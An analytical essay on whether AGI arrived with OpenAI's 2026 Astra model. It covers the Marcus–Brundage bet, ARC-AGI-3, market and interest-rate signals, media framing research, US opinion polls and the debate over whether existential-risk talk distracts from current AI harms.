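The evidence is strongest for the last two. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Astra resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. OpenAI had also tried an internal version of the model on ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least ten years. The model solved them for less than $2,000 each, though Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. This hardly matters for the bet, because at that price OpenAI could have made 500 attempts within the $1 million limit.

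The judges would have to decide whether any of these results is "paradigm-shifting", because a hard problem can be solved by a clever use of known methods. The Navier–Stokes proof is a stronger candidate, but it came from a different, unreleased model, so it could help Brundage win the bet without providing much evidence about Astra. The formalisation task is easier to judge. After advice from mathematicians, Marcus and Brundage suggested giving the system twenty papers from different areas, all of which it would have to formalise correctly.

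There is a case that Astra has succeeded at three of the ten tasks, but little or no case for the other seven. Marcus wrote after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

The bet sets a very high standard, however. Marcus and Brundage say that the book, the screenplay, the discovery and the formalised proofs are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, and therefore at least two of these four, which almost no human could do. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as things that a well-educated adult can do, but most well-educated adults would struggle to write the screenplay.

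Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts of AGI towards superintelligence. *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem's thread on Physics Forums, includes the objection that we don't use these tasks to measure human intelligence. Both objections would be decisive if the bet were a definition of AGI, but Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be *strong evidence* of generality. A system could therefore fail the test and still be general, so Marcus can use the list only to ask Huang for evidence, not to prove him wrong.

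### Why a full score isn't proof

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that even a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games are meant to reveal part of the gap between AI and that standard. A model that can't learn a game people learn easily is not yet AGI. A model that learns every game has closed that part of the gap, but others may remain.

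One such gap may be in work without the games' fixed rules and definite goals. Walsh adds that the games test how well a system adapts to something new and leave out many other parts of intelligence. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in OpenAI's launch post.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. A sceptical reader may wonder whether a group that always has another test will ever accept that AGI has arrived. Its co-founder François Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a reasonable stopping point, but it means that no single score can show that AGI has arrived.

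### What a declaration is worth

Nvidia has a lot to gain if people believe its chips produced AGI. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and hopes to sell the next 400,000 chips. Lochmiller's company borrows money to build data centres, and the claim that one of them is the birthplace of AGI may appeal to lenders. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence for the claim, though they don't make it false.

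Roytburg reports that Nvidia's share price fell by 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, so if he wanted to raise it, he failed. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year, which they could care about without believing in AGI.

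The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things. He would look instead at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates should rise. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

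They are far from that level, and Astra hardly moved them. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this as a sign that investors have tended to be disappointed.

Halperin's test works well for claims that AI is about to transform the economy, but it can't show whether AGI exists. An investor might think that Astra matches people at most mental tasks and still expect companies to take twenty years to make full use of it. Investors can also be wrong. Most of the forecasters whom Benjamin Todd scored underestimated AI, and bond traders may have made the same mistake.

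OpenAI's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* treats the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" as aimed at investors. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Yet OpenAI's official launch posts didn't use the term, which is odd if its fundraising depended on claiming AGI.

Declaring that AGI has arrived also has drawbacks. Siegler expects it to add to the backlash against AI, because people will read that AGI is here and then find that their computer still can't arrange their mother's trip home from the airport. The Algorithmic Bridge asks what miracle Astra would have to perform to meet the expectations its launch created. A company that has raised billions to build AGI must also explain why it needs billions more after saying it has succeeded.

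Brockman's wording avoided some of these problems. It attracted headlines, but OpenAI made no formal claim that anyone could hold it to. He was also freer to speak than a year earlier, when a formal declaration would have gone to a panel of experts under the contract with Microsoft.

### On to superintelligence

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. He also said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. According to Information Age, he said people at OpenAI would rather talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

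If AI keeps improving as unevenly as it has so far, it may become superhuman at many things before it reaches human level at the rest, and no one will be able to point to the day AGI arrived.

The change is also convenient because a company that has said it is in the AGI era needs a new goal, and superintelligence is still ahead. A ramp also has no threshold, so nobody can ask Altman to show that OpenAI has crossed one. Astra clearly doesn't meet the usual definition of superintelligence. But executives could loosen that definition too, and researchers haven't agreed on a test for either superintelligence or AGI.

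## How news and social media present AGI, and what the public thinks

Axios's headline about the launch of GPT-6 Astra attributed the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. Anyone who read only the headline would have missed Greg Brockman's hedges and mistaken one executive's opinion for the company's.

A *frame* is a shared way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some of its features over others. It usually reaches the public in stages. A speaker describes AGI to suit a purpose, such as raising money or getting a law passed. A journalist has room for only part of the description, and tends to choose the part that is newest or easiest to connect with something readers know. Readers remember even less, and repeat what fits their existing views.

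*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes how a warning could lose its point as people repeat it. Someone says that superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation. After a few retellings, only "superintelligence is coming" is left, and this excites investors. The paper's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings helped to interest Sam Altman in AGI. The example fits imperfectly because Altman had understood the warning and repeated it on his blog before he co-founded OpenAI. The paper presents the mechanism as plausible but does not measure it.

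Accounts of where these frames come from rest partly on opinion. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who mostly blamed technology companies, the media and science fiction. The scholars thought the best-known stories were either too hopeful, presenting AI as a silver bullet or a kind of magic, or too frightening, presenting it as taking over the world or people's jobs. But the interviewers had asked them which stories were dominant, and Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves.

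### A study of articles and tweets

Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1,391,195 posts by verified accounts on Twitter (now X) from January 2018 to April 2023. Because newspaper articles often cover several subjects, they used only the text within two sentences of a search term, about 84 words per article.

Nobody can read that much text, so they used a method called *discourse atoms* to find its topics. It starts by giving each word a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A program then looks for a smaller set of vectors, the atoms, that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild the vector of any word:

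word ≈ (weight₁ × atom₁) + (weight₂ × atom₂) + …

Only a few of the weights for each word are nonzero. "Chatbot", for instance, might be mostly a customer-service atom with some of a language-model atom mixed in. An atom is a list of numbers, so the researchers label it by looking at the words whose vectors are closest to it. Older methods ignore word order, and their topics tend to become muddled once there are more than about twenty. With discourse atoms, researchers can usually get 100 or 200 topics that still make sense.

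None of the topics that Anthis and colleagues list is labelled AGI. These come closest:

| Label | Collection | Some of the nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
| X-risk Campaigns | News | campaign to stop, doomsday, autonomous weapons |
| Humanlikeness | News | lifelike, humanlike, avatar, Klara, boyfriend |
| OpenAI | News | ousted, Altman, Meta |

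"Utopia" and "wipe out" are close to the same atom, which suggests that people on Twitter described the promise and the threat of AI in similar language. The "OpenAI" topic is about who ran the company, since "ousted" must refer mainly to Altman's dismissal in November 2023. "Klara" is probably the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The label "X-risk Campaigns" doesn't seem to fit well, because "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons" point to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which is about weapons that choose their own targets, not human extinction.

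The published list of topics is only a selection, so AGI's absence from it doesn't show that AGI was missing from the news. The search was also very broad. "Artificial general intelligence" was one of 47 search terms, alongside "robot", "big data" and "self-driving car", so any discussion of AGI was mixed in with articles on subjects such as robot vacuum cleaners. The terms didn't include "superintelligence" or the abbreviation "AGI", which people on Twitter usually use, so a tweet that said only "AGI by 2030" would not have been collected.

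### Three debates among AI professionals

Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 44 people who work in AI, whom they found through LinkedIn events. They conducted 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. From the interviews and the text, they identified three debates that each affect how AGI sounds to someone hearing about it.

One frame is about **how AI is made**. Experts write the rules for a top-down system, while a bottom-up system learns from data and may surprise its makers with what it can do. If abilities emerge as models grow, AGI can seem to require only buying enough chips. An entrepreneur the paper calls Eoin complained about this attitude, which he summed up as "why don't we just throw more AI at it?" The same frame can frighten people, because an ability that surprises the developers might be dangerous.

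Another is about **whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind**. A software engineer called the idea of an AI coworker "more a marketing ploy", while a man the paper calls Raymond was willing to give AI "status as an early proto-entity". Some interviewees took neither side. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought advanced models probably had no subjective experience and no overarching goal, and compared them to a "cacophony" of ten million personalities. His view suggests that a machine could be very capable without being much like a person, which Mark Gubrud's original definition of AGI also allowed.

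The last is about **whether to slow down or speed up**. The people interviewed tended to talk about either the benefits or the risks and seldom weighed the two. Some didn't want to discuss the risks at all. Sergio, a software engineer, said that when he hears "catastrophic" or other big words, "I switch off completely". If many people react as he does, warnings about extinction will mostly reach those who are already worried.

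The study has large gaps. All the text and interviews were in English, and most of the material was American. Verified accounts belonged mainly to public figures and organisations until Twitter began selling verification, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary users said. The study didn't cover Reddit or YouTube. The tweets end a month before leading scientists signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, and the articles end about 21 months before Jensen Huang first declared, in March 2026, that AGI had arrived. Anthis and colleagues therefore give a good account of the subjects people connected with AI while ChatGPT was becoming famous, but they didn't measure how often the press mentions AGI now.

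Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of AI coverage in The New York Times. In 2017 they reported growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare. So newspaper readers were encountering the fear of losing control of AI well before ChatGPT.

### Strong and weak narratives

Some researchers divide narratives about AI into "strong" and "weak" ones. Strong narratives describe machines that are humanlike or superintelligent, or that will transform society so much that we must act urgently. Weak narratives describe a particular use in a particular place, such as software that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays. A weak narrative can still be important, and "strong" here has little to do with John Searle's thesis about whether a computer can have a mind.

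*WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) applied this distinction to all eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 as part of its work on anticipating new technology. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they made the exercise seem urgent. The reports then went on to matters such as poor data, bias and missing infrastructure, but a journalist who read only the first page of a report that opened this way would come away with the strong version. The sample is small and comes from one organisation whose job is to give practical advice, so it shows little about newspapers.

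The distinction between weak and strong AI narratives has become harder to apply. The framework lists chatbots as a typical subject of weak narratives, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called chatbots AGI in 2023. The framework also classifies any story about AI as a powerful transformative force as strong, so a careful forecast of job losses is in the same category as a film about a robot uprising.

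Tucker writes that academic and public debate is mostly about strong narratives, and the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed had a similar impression. The topics in the newspapers and tweets look more mundane, and include surgery, banking, customer service and smart speakers. However, a list of topics doesn't show how many articles were about each one, and a single front-page story about the end of humanity may make more of an impression than fifty about customer service. Finding out which kind dominates would require counting the stories and checking what readers remember.

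### Whether people know the term

In February 2026, about half of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. In an August 2025 YouGov survey of 1,128 US adult citizens, 62% said they understood what AI is at least a fair amount.

Americans are less sure of the vocabulary. In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,000 of them what "LLM" stands for or means. Only 34% got it right, and 48% weren't sure. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind the chatbots that many of them use. None of these polls asked about "AGI", but it would be surprising if far more people could define a term that experts can't agree on. Pew Research Center asked what technology first comes to mind when people think about AI, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, while 6% mentioned generative AI or language models.

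Pollsters therefore tend to describe AGI instead of naming it, and the answers depend heavily on the description.

### When people expect it

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". Some 54% said that AI already was more intelligent (10%) or that it was very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (24%) to become so. Another 27% thought it unlikely, and 19% weren't sure.

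Five months earlier, YouGov had asked 1,770 US adults about nearly the opposite statement for Yahoo. According to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". If the same people had answered both polls, at least 15% of them would have said both that AI would probably surpass us, or already had, and that it probably never would. The wording is a more likely explanation for this contradiction than people changing their minds between the polls, though a few may have. Almost everyone accepts the first part of the Yahoo statement, that AI will continue to improve, and people who agree with that part may go along with the rest.

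Android Central's headline reported another result from the Yahoo poll, that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people. But an editor could have written a reassuring headline about the other result.

The survey question closest to asking when AGI will arrive comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the institute's survey of 2,000 US adults. After reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute describes the first figure as a majority, but it is just under half.

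People sound much more cautious when pollsters ask about particular jobs. In its spring poll, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work now, and how it will compare in ten years. Each person answered for 15 kinds, chosen at random, so each row below represents about 750 people.

| Task | AI is better now | AI is worse now | AI will be better in ten years | AI will be worse in ten years |
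|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 48% | 21% | 44% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |
| Running a business | 12% | 52% | 14% | 44% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |

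The public seems to expect little from AI in the next ten years. For 7 of the 22 tasks, more people thought AI was already at least as good as professionals than thought it was worse. When they were asked about a decade from now, that number rose to 10. If AGI has to match professionals at *most* kinds of work, their answers imply that it won't exist in 2036. That is hard to reconcile with half the country expecting expert-level AI by late 2027. The institute's respondents had just read that such AI might exist, and it is easier to believe in AI described in general terms than in a machine that could perform one's own surgery.

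Many Americans think AI already meets an easier standard by thinking at least as well as the average person. In July 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI released Astra, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can think better or worse than the average person. A majority of 58% said better (33%) or about the same (25%), while 29% said worse.

The answers also depend on what people think of the human in the comparison. Respondents who said AI thinks better than the average person outnumbered those who said it thinks worse by only 4 points. The gap was 13 points when the comparison was with Democrats and 15 when it was with Republicans, because supporters of each party had a low opinion of the other. AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump according to 52% of respondents, and better than Joe Biden according to 51%. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 people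 on the list, which included the respondents themselves, whom more people rated above AI than below it.

### Whether people want it

Most polls on this subject ask about AI in general rather than AGI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China, which is the reason President Trump usually gives for not slowing down.

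In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had found almost the same share, 63%, saying that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 19% calling the pace about right and 2% too slow. Another 16% were "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Some of the support for the current pace in AP-NORC's poll may therefore come from people who would have answered "not sure" in Pew's. The concern also crosses party lines. In a late May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

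These results are strong evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI, but not strong evidence that AGI is what worries them. Someone might think AI is moving too fast because of a nearby data centre or a child who has stopped writing essays. When YouGov asked in the spring about AI causing the end of the human race, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 45% was up from 37% in a YouGov poll a year earlier. By comparison, 63% were *very* concerned about misleading deepfakes.

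When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked directly about advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI the figure was 57%, with 40% wanting a halt until it is proven safe and 17% saying never. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible. The institute has a clear interest in these results, and few people would reject "proven safe" as a condition for any product. Still, the gap between 57% and 5% is too wide for the wording to explain all of it. An older YouGov poll in Britain, which didn't mention proof or safety, also found more opposition than support, with 43% saying human-level AI would make society worse and 26% saying it would make society better.

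News reports can make such opinions sound more absolute than they are. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covers an older YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. The article says that voters want regulation to stop superintelligence from "ever being achieved", but the question it quotes was about "delaying" it. The article also says the question was really about AGI. A voter who wanted to delay superintelligence by ten years could therefore be reported as wanting to ban AGI forever. When the Future of Life Institute offered a permanent ban on expert-level AI as a separate answer, only 17% chose it.

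## The argument that AGI talk distracts from current harms

Far more Americans are very concerned about deepfakes than about AI ending the human race, but many critics think journalists, donors and governments spend time and money on extinction risk that they should spend on problems like deepfakes. Their *distraction claim* is that attention to AGI, or to its existential risk, reduces the attention, money or law devoted to the harm AI already does.

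The argument has two versions. In one, fear of future AI displaces concern about present damage. A senator who spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on people the police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. In the other, people use the promised benefits of AGI to excuse present damage. A data centre may strain a town's water supply, but the AGI it helps to build will supposedly solve climate change. Gebru, Bender and colleagues warned against both in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), where they called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

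### When a promise excuses the damage

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the reasoning is that we should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem for us. Demis Hassabis made a milder case to the Guardian in August 2025. He accepted that AI would need a lot of energy, but said the gains for the climate alone would "far outweigh the energy costs". Müller and Spielkamp quote him in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights.

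This version of the argument works even if nobody overlooks the current harms. Hassabis didn't deny the energy use when his interviewer challenged him on it. The critics' complaint is that he has offered the public a bad bargain, so showing that newspapers still cover data centres wouldn't answer it. To judge the bargain, one would need to know whether the benefits will arrive, whether they depend on doing the damage first, and whether the people harmed will share in them.

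Müller and Spielkamp make the first and last of these points. AI might help to develop fusion power too late, or fusion power might not be enough. AI might also reduce the world's emissions without restoring the water that a data centre takes from a nearby town. The AI Now Institute adds that much of the remaining work on climate change, such as housing refugees and getting governments to cooperate, isn't a technical problem.

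*Predicted benefits, proven harms*, an essay in The Sociological Review, goes further and urges writers to stop mentioning AI's potential for good just to seem balanced, since the harms are proven and the social benefits "still speculative". "Speculative" is no longer a fair description of the benefits, which include AlphaFold's protein structures and the mathematical results of 2026. But neither has cut emissions, so they are weak evidence for the particular promise that Schmidt and Hassabis made.

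A critic can argue that fears about AGI distract from current harms without saying the same of its promises. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue at length that talk of extinction would take resources from present problems, but they also expect general-purpose AI to play an important part in clean power and climate research.

### The reply to the warnings of 2023

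The argument about fear became prominent in 2023 as a reply to a series of public warnings. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied three days later, writing as the team behind "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the dangers of large language models. Gebru had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper (she says the company fired her).

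They complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was an overstatement, because they also welcomed the letter's call for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. Their complaint about emphasis is easier to defend, because the letter's mention of "powerful digital minds" probably draws readers' attention away from the watermarks.

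In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had left Google in 2019 after organising its staff against a military drone contract. She responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that such warnings were "distracting us from what's real on the ground". She meant above all the power of a handful of corporations to decide what AI gets made and whom it serves.

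At the end of May leading scientists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and in June the journal Nature published an editorial against "doomsday talk". *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued mainly that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them, and that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. These arguments concern the effects of the talk, so they could hold even if the danger were real. The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), that the editorial had dismissed the danger itself "without engagement".

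That autumn the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini published *Unmasking AI*. As a graduate student at MIT, she had found that a face-recognition program registered her dark-skinned face only when she put on a white mask. Some of the field's most important photo collections were 70% male and more than 80% lighter-skinned. She told WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation* about several people American police had arrested after false matches, one in front of his young daughters. All of those she named have dark skin. In an excerpt from the book, in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she argues that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

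People at AI companies have made the claim too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, who said as Meta's president of global affairs that current problems deserved our full attention. Meta had a reason to play down the risk of extinction, because it was releasing models for anyone to download and some proposals for preventing a catastrophe would have restricted such releases. Blaise Agüera y Arcas works at Google, and in the year he wrote with Richards he also argued that AGI had already arrived. So people can make the claim without doubting AGI or sharing Whittaker's distrust of large companies.

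### Four things in limited supply

Fear of AGI can distract from work on current harms only if both depend on a resource that is hard to expand. Critics have named at least four possible resources, and a different group of people would lose out in each case.

Public attention is the most obvious thing that AGI talk could divert from current harms. Richards and colleagues point out that people take cues from one another about what to notice, so attention tends to gather on one subject. If that subject is AGI, this would hurt people who depend on publicity because they have little money or influence, such as a man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

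But the total amount of AI coverage may not be fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them on current harms. Then extinction becomes news, and the paper runs 200 a month, 80 of them on current harms. The share on current harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but readers see 20 more of those stories. The critic could still be right if the paper would have run 100 stories on current harms without the talk of extinction. Neither the share nor the count can show whether that talk distracts from current harms without an estimate of what the paper would have run otherwise.

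Talk of AGI can also distract from current harms by making them seem minor. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on a medical ethics blog, warns that privacy problems and misinformation look trifling beside doomsday. A reader might follow both subjects closely and still conclude that current harms can wait.

Müller and Spielkamp argue that AGI talk also diverts money and talent. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also looked through job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found more research posts on speculative dangers than on AI's effects on society. The advertisements are weak evidence, because they call their inspection "qualitative" and one of their examples of work on social effects is a job managing OpenAI's supply chain.

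Whether the $336 million took money from work on current harms depends on where it would have gone otherwise. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might have spent it on pandemics, in which case people studying biased software lost nothing. A government department with a fixed budget for AI research is different, because each grant for one sort of project leaves less for the others. Researchers' time is limited in the same way, since a young researcher who spends ten years trying to control superintelligence can't spend those years auditing welfare software.

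A parliament can pass only so many laws in a year. If AGI took up that time, it would hurt people who need a new right, such as the right to challenge a computer's decision about their benefits. Müller and Spielkamp note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction had access, but not that a bill on discrimination failed because of it.

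Richards and colleagues add that a law written to prevent extinction may be wrong for other problems. If the danger is an AI that escapes onto the internet, it makes sense to stop companies from releasing models openly. But the same rule could make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and for small firms to compete with Google. This objection applies however many laws a parliament can pass, because legislators would still have to give up some of one aim for the other.

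The last scarce resource is a say in defining the problem. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Nurses have something to contribute on whether a hospital should use a certain program, but hardly anyone will ask them how to align a superintelligence with human values. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the people who filter disturbing material out of AI products. They didn't think academics should decide for these groups either.

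Hinton gave the critics a good example when he said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that harm to poor, disabled or Black people can be existential for them. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argued that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that these people don't count until then.

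The critics' case is most convincing in principle when it concerns standing, or whose knowledge counts. A newspaper can add pages and a donor can give more, but a summit or a Senate hearing has one agenda, and whoever sets it decides whose knowledge is relevant. However, the critics also judge whose views should count. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, complains that Nature's editors dismissed as "fearmongering" the concerns of scientists who know the field far better than they do, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

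### A formal version

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the distraction claim into an argument with explicit premises. The premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
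|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, for investment | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; many others take part | More likely their existing power | It could |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
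| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest not | Evidence points the other way | It could |

They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", though they allow that there may be some distraction. Their best point is that executives can gain great influence over policy without warning about the end of the world, as those in the tobacco and energy industries did.

The finding is narrower than it sounds, because this version of the argument fails if any one of the four effects is missing. A critic would have grounds to complain of distraction even if only one were present, for example if extinction talk had changed nothing except which bills a parliament debated.

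The four effects also leave out most of what the critics say is scarce. They don't include researchers' careers, charitable funding or newspaper space, and they cover standing only as the influence of executives. Richards and colleagues made the fullest case about limited resources, but Swoboda and colleagues discuss their essay under a different argument, about whether people could stop a dangerous AI in time. On scarcity, Swoboda and colleagues reply briefly that attention and resources aren't always zero-sum, so one side's gain needn't be the other's loss. That is true, but it leaves open how often one side does gain at the other's expense.

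They also deal only with fear. Schmidt's defence of data centres doesn't depend on existential risk, so their finding doesn't apply to that version of the claim.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues attacked, so he was helping to judge a complaint about his own employer's campaign. That is a reason to look hard at how the authors chose the premises, particularly since they say they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" than with presenting a plausible line of thought. It is no reason to dismiss the paper, because the first page states his affiliation, the other six authors give universities or a military academy as theirs, and anyone can check the reasoning. "Unsupported" also means only that the critics hadn't produced the evidence, not that anyone had shown them to be wrong.

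### Why not worry about both?

Price asks why we shouldn't care about present and future risks together, since decisions made now will limit people's later choices. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME in August 2023, the young AI researchers Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some measures address both kinds of risk. If a company has to let outsiders test a model before release, the testers can check whether it shows racial bias and whether it gives help with biological weapons.

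Other measures help with only one of the two concerns. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing about an AI that escapes human control. So whether the concerns reinforce each other depends on the measure, and they could conflict over restricting the release of models.

Critics can also use the reply. If fixing present problems is the way to prevent a catastrophe, campaigners could stop mentioning extinction and lose very little, which is close to what Richards and colleagues recommend. Müller and Spielkamp describe how neglecting current harms might itself lead to disaster: violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with existential threats. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they can fairly say that few people worried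 about extinction have tried to either.

Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory. They think this fails in practice because longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, and no present harm can outweigh the result. This is a good objection to anyone who sets priorities purely by that calculation, but most people who fear AI don't, and a legislator can vote for both safety tests and a privacy law.

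### The missing premise

Calling something a distraction implies that it gets more attention than it deserves. The claim that AGI talk distracts from current harms therefore has two parts: that the talk takes attention away from those harms, and that the harms deserve that attention more.

In an interview with El País in April 2024, Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing on it took attention from more important things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might agree with her that deepfakes get less attention as a result, but still think the tradeoff worthwhile. A person who puts it at zero would object to spending money on preventing extinction even if none of that money came from work on current harms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the danger is, which can't be settled by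 counting headlines or laws.

Price thinks the critics have the burden of proof. His rule, "big bang, low bar," is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude yardstick. He argues that we should want extinction to be at least that unlikely, and that Nature's editors could not show that it was.

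Price's rule is a strong answer to an editorial that called in its headline for people to stop talking. It is weaker against Richards and colleagues, who accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile and object only to making it a global priority. The rule sets a low bar for which risks to look into, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them. An emergency room checks everyone with chest pain because a missed heart attack can be fatal, but the hospital doesn't give cardiology its whole budget.

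Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as a precedent for spending relatively little on a risk that could wipe us out. That seems reasonable now that astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit us in the next century. But nobody can survey future AI systems in the same way.

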